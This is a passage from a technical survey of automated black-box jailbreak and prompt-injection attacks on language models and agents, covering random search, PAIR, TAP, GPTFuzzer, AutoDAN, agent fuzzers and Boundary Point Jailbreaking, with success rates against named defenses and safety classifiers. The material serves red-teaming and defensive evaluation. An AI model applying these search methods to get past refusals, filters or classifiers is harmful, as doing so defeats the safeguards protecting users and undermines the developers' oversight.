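| Start | table river seven soft | −6.0 (0.25%) | |
| 1 | table crayon label soft | −4.8 (0.8%) | Keep |
| 2 | table crayon Monday bread | −5.1 (0.6%) | Undo |
| 3 | rhyme palette label soft | None, input filter blocks | Undo |

After three queries, the forbidden word is more than three times as likely as before, though still very unlikely. The third suffix might have been the best, but without a score the attacker has to drop it. The score also doesn't account for the output filter. A suffix could raise the probability to 90% and still produce only refusals. The attacker would then do better to aim for one of the odd spellings that the filter misses.

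If the rewriter is switched on again, the same prompt gets a different score each time. Andriushchenko and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with GPT-4 Turbo, which returned varying log-probabilities for 1,000 identical queries, even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Noise interferes with random search, which compares every new suffix with the best score so far. If noise inflated that score, the search rejects real improvements until the attacker measures the current suffix again. The researchers report that the noise made their search less effective but did not stop it.

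### Results and required access

The targets were models from 2023 and 2024, and an attack counted as a success if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10. On 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, the template alone never worked, random search raised the success rate to 50%, and self-transfer raised it to 100%. On Llama-3-8B, random search without self-transfer raised the rate from 0% to 100%. On GPT-4 Turbo, random search and self-transfer together raised it from 28% to 96%.

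The template sometimes mattered more than the search. Against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG suffixes, the standard template with search and self-transfer succeeded on only 12% of requests. A different template, which showed the model an example of a compliant answer, succeeded on 90% before any search and 100% after it. An evaluator who had run only the standard attack would have called R2D2 robust. The standard template's success also varied between models, since it worked on every request to GPT-3.5 and on none to GPT-4o.

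The first word of an answer is also a crude target for optimization. With 60-token suffixes, the search often got the model to begin with "Sure" and then answer an unrelated question.

The search needs an interface that returns the probability of one chosen word at the start of the answer. From December 2023, OpenAI provided the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough because a good template can usually move the chosen word into the top 20. OpenAI later changed its interface in a way that hampered attacks that read the probabilities of arbitrary tokens, but the change didn't stop this attack, which needs only the top 20.

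Anthropic provided no probabilities, so the researchers could not run random search on Claude. They instead tried suffixes from GPT-4, which worked on 96% to 100% of requests for four Claude models and on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. But Anthropic did let users write the opening words of the model's answer. With this feature, the template had a 100% success rate on every Claude model tested, without any search, though the judge was unreliable on Claude 2.1.

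### PAIR: a language model reads the replies

An attacker without access to scores can still use the text of the replies. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge grades the answer. The attacker model then gets the prompt, answer and grade, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. It keeps a record of all its earlier attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

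The target's replies can give the attacker model information that a log-probability doesn't contain. On the toy pipeline, the first question might produce "a reddish blue, like lavender". The attacker model can infer that the target can identify the color but isn't naming it, so it prompts for a six-letter answer to a crossword clue. If the target replies "violet", which also has six letters, the next prompt can supply the first letter.

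Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in 30 parallel conversations of up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests for Vicuna-13B, with an average of 10 queries per success, and on 48% for GPT-4, with an average of 24. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests for Vicuna, using 256,000 queries per request. PAIR succeeded on only 4% of requests for Llama-2-7B and 0% for Claude 2.1.

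PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, and they got past defenses that removed gibberish more often than GCG's did. When prompts that had worked on the undefended Vicuna were sent unchanged through two defenses, PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 39% with SmoothLLM and to 81% with a perplexity filter. GCG's success rate was 5% with SmoothLLM and 3% with the filter.

How much PAIR gains from reading the replies is less clear. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, later attempts helped less and less, and in conversations of more than 50 attempts the attacker model began to repeat itself. Prompts based on role-play alone accounted for 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna. Much of PAIR's success may therefore come from trying many plausible scenarios rather than refining any of them. The later study by Beyer and colleagues did find that PAIR's prompts improved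 over time, but less consistently than GCG's.

### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns PAIR's separate conversations into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards those that are no longer requests for the original information, so they use no queries. The target answers the rest, the evaluator grades the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go into the next round. Ten rounds take at most about 340 queries, but successful runs stop much earlier.

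On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 40 queries for PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed one part of TAP at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with 23 queries. Without branching, the rate was 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per request to make up for its fewer attempts. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the rate was 72% and queries rose to 55, partly because off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and leave none for useful ones.

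### What a query costs and what it reveals

A random-search query takes less compute than a PAIR or TAP query because it needs only the first token of the target's answer, while PAIR and TAP need about 150 tokens, plus calls to an attacker model and a judge. But most random-search queries test changes that don't help, because the score contains no information about what to change next.

On the attacker's own hardware, the two approaches take similar amounts of time. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran 4,000 steps on Llama-3-8B in 21 minutes on one graphics processor, about a third of a second per step. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 steps, or about a minute. PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about 3 cents per success on Vicuna. On a service that counts queries, however, 10 queries attract much less attention than 200.

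The ranking reverses on harder targets. TAP succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-2-7B, the same rate as PAIR, whereas random search reached 100% with its template and self-transfer. Random search can find strings that nobody would write and that the attacker model in PAIR or TAP would not generate. It also had a larger budget and a template hand-designed for the purpose, so these results don't compare the search methods alone.

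### Hidden scores, rounded scores and fixed refusals

If a provider hides its model's scores, random search loses the number it depends on, but PAIR and TAP are unaffected. The attacker could in principle estimate the missing probability by sampling answers. In the toy example, the first change raised the probability of the forbidden word from 0.25% to 0.8%. Detecting that difference reliably by counting answers would take about 2,500 answers for each suffix (at 5% significance and 80% power), whereas reading the log-probability takes one query per suffix.

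Rounding removes only part of the information. If the service rounds probabilities to whole percentages, the start of the toy search scores 0% and queries 1 and 2 both score 1%, so the attacker can see the first improvement but not the difference between the two suffixes. Rounding hinders the search most early on, when every probability is close to zero and an improvement from 0.1% to 0.4% still rounds to 0%. The attacker can accept changes that leave the score the same, letting the suffix drift until a change has a visible effect. If the pipeline includes a random rewriter, the attacker can also average many rounded scores. A suffix with a higher true probability gets rounded up more often, so the average recovers some of the lost detail, but this takes more queries.

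A fixed refusal is a bigger problem for PAIR and TAP. Both filters in the toy pipeline return the same sentence, so if the crossword question gets a refusal, the input filter may have blocked it, or the model may have produced the forbidden word and the output filter caught it. The attacker model cannot distinguish a hopeless attempt from one that nearly worked. The judge gives all blocked attempts the lowest grade, so TAP chooses arbitrarily among them, and only its check for off-topic prompts still works. Random search has the same problem unless the service returns probabilities along with the refusal.

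Mehrotra and colleagues tested a setup of this kind by using Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, to check each target model's answers. If Llama Guard classified an answer as unsafe, the system returned a fixed refusal instead. The table shows success rates on the same 50 requests.

| Target | TAP, no guard | TAP, guard | PAIR, no guard | PAIR, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 60% | 39% |
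| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 78% | 76% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 78% | 86% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 24% | 48% |

With the guard in place, TAP's success rate fell only slightly on most targets, but it sometimes needed more queries (50 instead of 16 on GPT-4o). PAIR's success rate fell much more on three of the five targets. Its improvement on Claude 3 Opus is very unlikely to be caused by the guard and suggests that these figures are noisy.

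The guard was also weak. When Chao and colleagues compared possible judges with human annotators, Llama Guard missed 47% of jailbreaks. If it missed a similar share here, about half the harmful answers got through, and TAP only had to keep trying until one did. The test therefore doesn't show that TAP can make progress when a strict filter hides every near miss. Attacks designed for one-bit feedback address that case.

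### Do larger budgets help?

PAIR and TAP became standard baselines, and researchers still build on them. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), for example, starts from TAP. But Nasr and colleagues complain that evaluators run generic attacks such as TAP on small budgets, without adapting them to the defense, and then report the defense as robust. Their own evolutionary search, which also used language models to rewrite and grade attempts but had far more computing power, broke defenses that had looked nearly perfect. Search guided by text can therefore be much more effective than the default settings of PAIR and TAP suggest, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the larger budget from that of the better search.

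*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) ran PAIR once with its usual small budget and once with 512 answers from the target per request, the same budget as the other attacks in the comparison. The extra queries alone did not make PAIR as strong as attacks that use trained attacker models. The strongest existing attack on undefended models was Jailbreak-R1, whose attacker model had been fine-tuned for the task, and the paper's own trained attacker matched or exceeded it.

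When people checked the results in the same study, they found that automatic judges had overstated success rates by up to 213%. This is especially concerning for PAIR and TAP, because a judge's grades guide their search. An evaluator should therefore have a second judge or a person check the successes.

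## Evolutionary search and fuzzing over prompt templates

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every request. An attacker can reuse what worked on earlier requests by searching for *templates*, texts with an empty slot for any request. On the toy pipeline, one template might turn every question into a crossword clue, and the attacker could fill the slot with a question about mixing paint or about the color of lavender. The attacker keeps the templates that work in a pool and alters or combines them to make new ones.

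Software testers look for bugs in much the same way. *Fuzzing*, which dates from 1990, means feeding a program random or partly random inputs until one crashes it. AFL, a popular fuzzer, keeps a pool of inputs known as *seeds*. It picks a seed, mutates it, and runs the program on the result. The mutated input joins the pool if it crashes the program or reaches code that no earlier input has reached. The second criterion, called *coverage*, lets the fuzzer build on inputs that haven't caused a crash.

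A language model doesn't crash when it breaks its developer's rules, so the fuzzer needs a judge to read the answers. The model also runs much the same computation for every prompt, so the fuzzer can't use code coverage to measure progress.

### GPTFuzzer

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, adapted AFL's loop to jailbreaks. They began with 77 templates that people had written by hand, and repeated four steps:

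1. Choose a template from the pool.
2. Have ChatGPT mutate it.
3. Put a harmful question into the slot and send the prompt to the target.
4. Add the new template to the pool if the judge decides that the target complied. Otherwise, discard it.

A language model mutates the templates because AFL's usual mutations would turn prose into nonsense. It writes a new template in the same style, merges two templates, adds text at the beginning, shortens the template, or rephrases it. The judge is a small classifier that the researchers trained on answers they had labeled. On 1,540 answers to new questions, it was right 96% of the time and took 37 seconds, while GPT-4 was right 92% of the time and took nearly an hour and a half.

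One of their examples shows the difference between a static and an adaptive attack. A template that had worked on an older version of ChatGPT failed on a newer one with improved refusals. Adding new text to the start of the template made it work on both versions. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) later applied the same loop to prompt injection.

### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer has to divide its queries between templates that have done well and templates it has barely tried. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A common solution gives each template an *upper confidence* score and picks the highest:

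$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the template's mutations so far, $n$ is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen the template, $N$ is the total number of trials, and $c$ is a constant. The square-root term is a bonus for templates with few trials.

Suppose template A has had 3 successes in 10 trials and template B has had 1 in 2. With $c=1$ and $N=12$, the scores are

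$$A:\; 0.3+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln 12}{10}} \approx 1.0 \qquad\quad B:\; 0.5+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln 12}{2}} \approx 2.1$$

The fuzzer tries B next, mainly because two trials reveal so little about it. If B then fails five times in a row, its score drops to 1.04 while A's creeps up to 1.05, and the fuzzer returns to A. (GPTFuzzer divides by $n+1$ instead of $n$, which gives 0.97 and 1.79 and leads to the same choice.)

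Yu and colleagues worried that this rule would settle on the first template that did well and its descendants, and never discover better ones elsewhere in the pool. They therefore arranged the templates in a tree, with each mutation below its parent. The fuzzer walks down the tree, picking the highest-scoring child at each step. It sometimes stops early so that older templates get another chance, and it reduces the reward for successes far down the tree so that it is less likely to keep extending one long line of descendants.

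Each selection rule had 50,000 queries against Llama-2-7B-Chat, and its score was the share of 100 harmful questions that its best single template got the model to answer. Taking turns through the pool scored 29%, random choice 37%, the upper confidence rule 55%, and the family tree rule 60%. Using past results to choose seeds clearly helped, though the gap between the last two rules is too small to say which is better. Variety in the mutations also mattered. With only one type of mutation, the best template worked on between 23% (shortening) and 47% (merging) of the questions.

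### How much depends on the seeds

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of the 77 handwritten templates worked on 20% of the 100 questions, and 47 worked on none. For 46 of the questions, no template worked. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer with different starting pools, first on each of those 46 questions separately, with up to 500 queries per question, and then on all 100 questions together.

| Starting pool | Resistant questions broken | Average queries | Best template, all questions | Best five templates, all questions |
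|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

On single questions, good seeds made an enormous difference, but these runs involved hardly any evolution. A template joins the pool only if it succeeds, and a success also ended the run. Assuming that each question started with a fresh pool, every template the fuzzer tried was a direct mutation of a handwritten one. The upper confidence rule also couldn't favor better seeds, because every seed's average reward was zero until the run was over. With equal rewards, the rule picks the seed with the fewest trials, so it cycled through the seeds.

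In the runs on all 100 questions, the starting pool mattered much less. Even starting from templates that had never worked, the search found a set of five that covered 93% of the questions. Yu and colleagues credit the larger budget. Another likely reason is that each template was tried on every question and scored as a fraction between 0 and 1, so a template that worked on just one question could join the pool and be improved from there. Testing every question also meant that 50,000 queries were enough for only 500 templates.

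The resulting templates also worked on models the fuzzer had not queried. After a run of 80,000 queries against three other models together, the five best templates succeeded on over 90% of new questions against Claude 2 and over 60% against GPT-4. However, GPTFuzzer never alters the question, so a keyword filter could still catch the prompt. Yu and colleagues also concede that the new templates resemble the handwritten ones and that the method rarely finds a new kind of attack.

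### AutoDAN's genetic algorithm

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) scores each prompt as GCG does, by the log-probability of a compliant opening. Two prompts that both get a refusal still have different scores, so the search can favor the one closer to working. The attack needs no gradient, but it needs these probabilities, which the researchers computed from the weights of open models.

AutoDAN is a *genetic algorithm*, in which better prompts have more offspring. GPT-4 first rewrites a well-known handwritten jailbreak into a varied population. In every generation, the best 10% survive unchanged, and the attack draws parents for the remaining places with probabilities proportional to $e^{S}$, where $S$ is the score. If three prompts score −1, −2 and −3, it chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Half the pairs of parents exchange sentences at up to five points, and GPT-4 rewrites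 1% of the offspring.

When the search only exchanged sentences, the loss eventually stopped falling, so Liu and colleagues added a second level that searches over words. It assigns each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and replaces words with near-synonyms that have higher averages. The algorithm runs five rounds of this word search before each exchange of sentences.

AutoDAN succeeded on 61% of 520 harmful requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat without a system prompt, compared with 45% for GCG. A perplexity filter reduced GCG's success rate to 0% but did not affect AutoDAN's, because AutoDAN's prompts remain readable prose. In these figures, any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates without a filter were 66% for AutoDAN and 43% for GCG.

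AutoDAN also depends on its seed. A simplified version that started from a neutral instruction of similar length succeeded on 27% of the requests. Starting from the handwritten jailbreak raised this to 42%, and having GPT-4 make the mutations raised it to 56%. The word search accounts for the rest of the full method's success rate. The search matters just as much as the seed, since the handwritten jailbreak alone succeeded on only 2%.

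Prompts optimized on Llama 2 worked on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on less than 1% of requests to GPT-4. Liu and colleagues also report that the algorithm does poorly on Llama 2 with a strong system prompt, and they compare this problem to a vanishing gradient. Scoring every prompt is apparently not enough if none of the mutations changes the score much.

### What a yes-or-no score does to selection

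Suppose a round produces eight candidates, each with a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns only whether each one succeeded. In 92% of rounds, all eight fail, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them and the choice of parents is random. This can continue for many rounds, and once a candidate succeeds, the attacker may no longer need to select parents.

In attacks on *agents*, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, the attacker typically learns only whether the attack succeeded. In *AgentVigil* (first released as AgentFuzzer), Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who can plant text where an agent will read it but can't see inside the agent. For example, the attacker emails the victim hidden instructions to forward data, then checks whether the data arrives.

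Their fuzzer uses the same five mutations as GPTFuzzer and a similar family tree, but it scores each template on a whole set of tasks. The score is a weighted sum of the template's success rate and a bonus for succeeding on tasks that no earlier template had broken. The bonus restores a form of coverage, measured over tasks instead of code. Suppose one template succeeds on four of ten tasks, all of which the fuzzer had already broken, and another succeeds on three, two of them for the first time. If both terms have a weight of 1 and the bonus is the fraction of the ten tasks that are newly broken, the first template scores 0.4 and the second scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the second ranks higher despite its lower success rate.

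Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 71% on AgentDojo against an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini, and 70% on VWA-adv, a test for agents that use websites, against one built on GPT-4o. Both rates are nearly double those of the attacks that come with the tests. The templates succeeded 65% and 59% of the time on tasks the fuzzer had not used. Small models such as Llama-3-8B are sufficient for the mutations.

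Scoring over many tasks doesn't help an attacker who cares about only one, but a tester who runs the agent can get more information by watching what it does. *VeriGrey* (2026) uses the sequence of tools the agent calls as feedback, so it can distinguish an agent that looked up the attacker's address but never sent the email from one that ignored the planted text. Real attackers usually can't observe these calls, but developers testing their own agents can. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) runs the test inside the agent's browser and uses a language model to direct the mutations.

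### A critic and an archive

Nasr and colleagues had the same problem when they designed their search attack, and did not find log-probabilities useful either. They had a second language model, the critic, read the target's output, comment on it, and grade the attempt from 1 to 10. An agent might get a 1 for ignoring the planted text and a 4 for considering the instruction but deciding against it.

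The mutator is also a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget. Its fixed instructions describe the attacker's goal, the tool calls that would achieve it, and the feedback the mutator will receive. In each round, it reads a selection of earlier attempts with their grades and comments and writes eight new triggers. GPTFuzzer picks one of five mutations at random, whereas this mutator can use the comments to work out why an attempt failed and change the part responsible.

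Such a search can still get stuck if its best attempts all resemble each other. To prevent this, Nasr and colleagues store attempts with *MAP-Elites*, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The algorithm divides candidates into cells by properties that the user chooses, in this case length and diversity, and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. Nasr and colleagues also divide the attempts among several separate populations.

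Suppose the search has produced two short triggers of a familiar type, graded 7 and 6, and a long, unusual one graded 3. A pool that holds only the two highest-graded triggers would keep the 7 and the 6. MAP-Elites puts the first two in the same cell and the third in another, so it keeps the 7 and the 3. The unusual trigger may not lead to a successful attack, but it gives the mutator a second type of trigger to vary. Maintaining this variety takes queries, and *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) lists the large number of evaluations as the algorithm's drawback.

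The MAP-Elites archive may not be essential. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simple evolutionary algorithm with a single database, and MAP-Elites outperformed it in only a few settings. They doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. If they are right, most of the attack's strength comes from the mutator and the critic.

### Results on single defenses

Nasr and colleagues ran the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, and allowed up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows success rates for AgentDojo's static attack, then for the search. Meta-SecAlign appears as a column because it is a model, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

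| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
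| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to focus on it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. On three of the four models, the search broke both defenses in at least 95% of scenarios. On Gemini, the defenses barely changed the median number of queries before the first success, which was 13 without a defense and 14 with either of them. Many of the successful triggers presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before the user's task, so focusing more on the user's task gave the agent no reason to skip that step.

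GPT-5 Mini is an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defenses add no robustness to the undefended model. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a gap that chance would rarely produce with 80 scenarios. The researchers believe they could raise the success rate by running several searches in parallel, which is plausible because results varied a lot between runs.

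Meta-SecAlign's developers reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5%. The evolutionary search reached 96%. It needed a median of 37 queries on Meta-SecAlign, compared with 14 on ordinary Llama 3.3, so the training did make the attack slightly harder.

The last four defenses in the table are *detectors*, separate classifiers that look for planted instructions. PIGuard was the most resistant, perhaps partly because it blocks too much. With PIGuard in place, the agent built on Gemini completed 39% of its users' tasks, down from 74%. Overblocking doesn't guarantee security, however, because Protect AI's detector reduced the agent's usefulness by the same amount and the search still succeeded 90% of the time. The search also received each detector's confidence score along with its decision, which a real attacker might not have.

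Most searches leveled off after 100 to 200 queries, so extra queries would probably be more useful in new runs than in longer ones. The search produced many approaches unprompted, including encodings, other languages and fake system messages, but Nasr and colleagues noticed none that were completely new. Many of its ideas probably come from text about jailbreaks in Gemini's training data, whereas GPTFuzzer draws on a pool of handwritten templates.

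### Learning which ingredients to combine

If attackers mostly recombine known ideas, they can try to learn which combinations work. WildTeaming, a method from 2024, gives an attacker model a harmful request and some jailbreak tactics, drawn at random from large collections. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses about 50,000 of these requests and 13,000 tactics. One request and two tactics can form over 8 trillion combinations. The attacker will never try most of them, so keeping an upper confidence score for each is impractical.

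Zymet and colleagues instead train a small neural network to predict which combinations of tactics will succeed. Its inputs are embeddings of the request and each tactic, so a success with one tactic also raises the predictions for similar tactics. In each trial, the network scores 500 random combinations. The attacker model, Mixtral, turns the highest-scoring one into a prompt, the target answers, and a safety classifier judges the answer. The network then learns from the classifier's judgment.

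To keep exploring, the method uses *Thompson sampling*. The network estimates an average reward for each combination and its own uncertainty about that estimate, then draws a random score from a bell curve with that average and width. If one combination has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the second gets the higher score and is chosen about a quarter of the time. Zymet and colleagues tested a *subtle* version with high uncertainty, which explores more, and an *aggressive* version with low uncertainty. The table shows success rates over 10,000 trials with one tactic per prompt, with the number of different requests that succeeded in parentheses.

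| Target | Random combinations | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% (2,408) | 36% (3,021) | 57% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% (864) | 16% (1,321) | 45% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% (1,763) | 25% (2,240) | 56% (1,900) |

Each trial gives only one bit of feedback, but selection still works because random combinations succeed often enough for the network to learn from them, and the network generalizes from one combination to others. If the target almost never complied, nearly all of the network's initial feedback would be zeros.

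The aggressive version succeeded most often, but often on the same requests. On Llama-3-70B, its 4,500 successes covered only 1,052 requests, about four per request, and the prompts were more alike than those from random combinations. Neither version can reuse a combination that has already succeeded, so the repetition comes from pairing the same requests with new tactics. The subtle version had about a third as many successes but covered more requests. A developer who wants training data for a safer model may therefore prefer it, while the aggressive version is enough to show that a defense fails.

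The trained network also transferred to other models. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded on Llama-3-70B 25% of the time without further training, compared with 9% for random combinations. This suggests that training on an easy target before moving to a hard one could overcome the shortage of early successes.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Zymet and colleagues report success rates of 100% against Mistral-7B and 93% against Llama-3-70B. They compare these with published figures for other attacks, including 24% for TAP on Llama-3-70B and 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers its own tactics. But their attack had up to 150 attempts per request, and the comparison doesn't include random combinations given the same number of attempts. If a random combination succeeds 9% of the time, as in the earlier test, and all requests are equally hard, at least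 one of 150 attempts would almost always succeed. Random choice would do worse than that in practice because real requests differ in difficulty, but the HarmBench result alone doesn't show how much of the attack's success comes from learning and how much from making many attempts.

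## Attacks that see only blocked or not blocked

When every candidate gets the same refusal, an attack has no basis for choosing among them. Researchers who attack image classifiers solved a similar problem years ago, but their solution relies on a measure of distance that text doesn't have.

### Starting from a success

If an image classifier returns only a label, an attacker can't tell how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) therefore introduce the *Boundary Attack*, which starts from a picture that already has a wrong label, such as random pixels, and gradually makes it more like the original while keeping the label wrong.

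Each step has two parts. The attack first moves the picture sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the picture slightly toward the original and checks again. It undoes any move that restores the correct label. The sideways moves also help set the step size. Up close, the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat, so about half of these moves should keep the label wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too large.

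On VGG-19, a classifier for photographs, the Boundary Attack's median squared change per pixel value was $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Two attacks that used the classifier's gradients needed changes of $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$, so the Boundary Attack did about as well with labels alone. It used many more queries, partly because the moves it undoes provide little information.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failed moves too. From a picture $x$ on the boundary, their attack tries $B$ small moves of length $\delta$ in random directions $u_b$ and computes

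$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. Suppose that moves to the right and up keep the label wrong, while moves to the left and down restore the correct one. The four terms are then (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), points diagonally away from the boundary. The attack takes a step in that direction, then returns to the boundary by binary search: it repeatedly tests the midpoint between a picture with a wrong label and one with the correct label. As $\delta$ shrinks, the expected direction of the estimate approaches that of the true gradient. According to *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJump outperformed the Boundary Attack against several defenses when both had the same number of queries.

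The estimate works only at the boundary. Deep inside the region of wrong labels, every $\phi$ is +1, so the formula averages random directions. *ADBA* (2024) uses the same principle to compare two directions. The attacker only needs to find a distance at which one direction fools the classifier and the other doesn't, not exactly where each one crosses the boundary.

### Why text has no such distance

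On images, these attacks always have a measure of progress, because a picture closer to the original is better as long as its label stays wrong. An attacker on the toy pipeline can also start from a question that passes, such as one about cleaning brushes. But there is no midpoint between that question and one that tries to elicit the word "purple", so binary search has nothing to test. Counting changed words doesn't help much either, since one word can turn a harmless question into a forbidden one.

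Earlier one-bit attacks on text classifiers also had a different goal, which was to find the smallest change to a given text that would alter its label. In a jailbreak, the request has to stay intact, but the trigger placed in front of it can be any text. The trigger has no original to stay close to, so the attacker needs another way to compare triggers.

### Only inputs near the boundary are informative

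Suppose the toy pipeline's input filter blocks every prompt with a score above 0.5, and the attacker can't see the scores. The attacker has three candidate triggers to put in front of a question. Trigger A lowers any question's score by 0.05, B by 0.10 and C by 0.15.

| Question | Score alone | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which color has six letters and starts with p? | 1.00 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
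| What do red and blue make? | 0.62 | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| Which color goes best with yellow? | 0.57 | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| How do I clean a brush? | 0.20 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The attacker wants an answer to the first question but can't use it to find the best trigger, because it is blocked with every trigger. The question about brushes doesn't help either, since it is never blocked. Only the two questions in the middle are blocked with some triggers and not with others, so the attacker can use them to compare triggers.

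*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* expresses this with an identity similar to one that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection. Let $f(a)$ be the fitness of trigger $a$, here the share of test questions that it gets past the filter, and let $w(a)$ be the weight that selection gives it. If $r$ is the population before selection and $p$ the population after it, the average fitness changes by

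$$\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_r[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_r(f,w)}{\mathbb{E}_r[w]}$$

On the two middle questions, the triggers have fitness 0, 0.5 and 1. If the attacker keeps only the best one, the weights are 0, 0 and 1. The covariance between weight and fitness is 1/6 and the average weight is 1/3. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, so selection raises the average fitness from 0.5 to 1. On the first question alone, all three triggers have fitness 0, so the covariance is 0 whatever the weights, and the average fitness stays at 0.

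Adding uninformative questions to the test doesn't change the ranking. On all four questions, the triggers score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so their order is the same, but the test uses twice as many queries. Choosing questions at random can waste many more queries. If only 1% of the possible questions separate the current candidates, a random set of 50 has about a 61% chance of containing none of those questions.

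The attacker can therefore start with easier questions and move to harder ones as the trigger improves. Once a trigger lowers scores by 0.3, questions that score about 0.8 on their own become informative. In the toy example, this process must eventually reach the real question if better triggers exist, because each trigger has the same effect on every question. With a real filter, a trigger might exploit a quirk of the easy questions and fail on the hard one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* states the condition that rules this out, but doesn't prove that real classifiers meet it.

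### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned these ideas into an attack on deployed systems and published it in February 2026. The attack uses a series of intermediate targets between harmless text and the real request. At each stage, it looks for *boundary points*, test inputs that get past the classifier with some of the current triggers but not with others. It tests all triggers on the same inputs, which makes comparisons less noisy, as shared random draws do in attacks on randomized defenses. The researchers withheld their code, the triggers for the deployed systems, and some details of the method.

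The attack's first target was a simple classifier, a small OpenAI model instructed to answer "block" or "allow". The attack succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Using the series of easier targets without boundary points took about five times as long, and random triggers did not succeed within the budget.

The two real targets were classifiers for biological misuse. One was the version of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. These classifiers are named after a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which guides the generation of their training examples. The other target was OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The scores in the table are the percentage of points that answers earned on a rubric of specific technical details, using questions that the attack had not trained on.

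| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the trigger | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of these queries | \$330 | \$210 |
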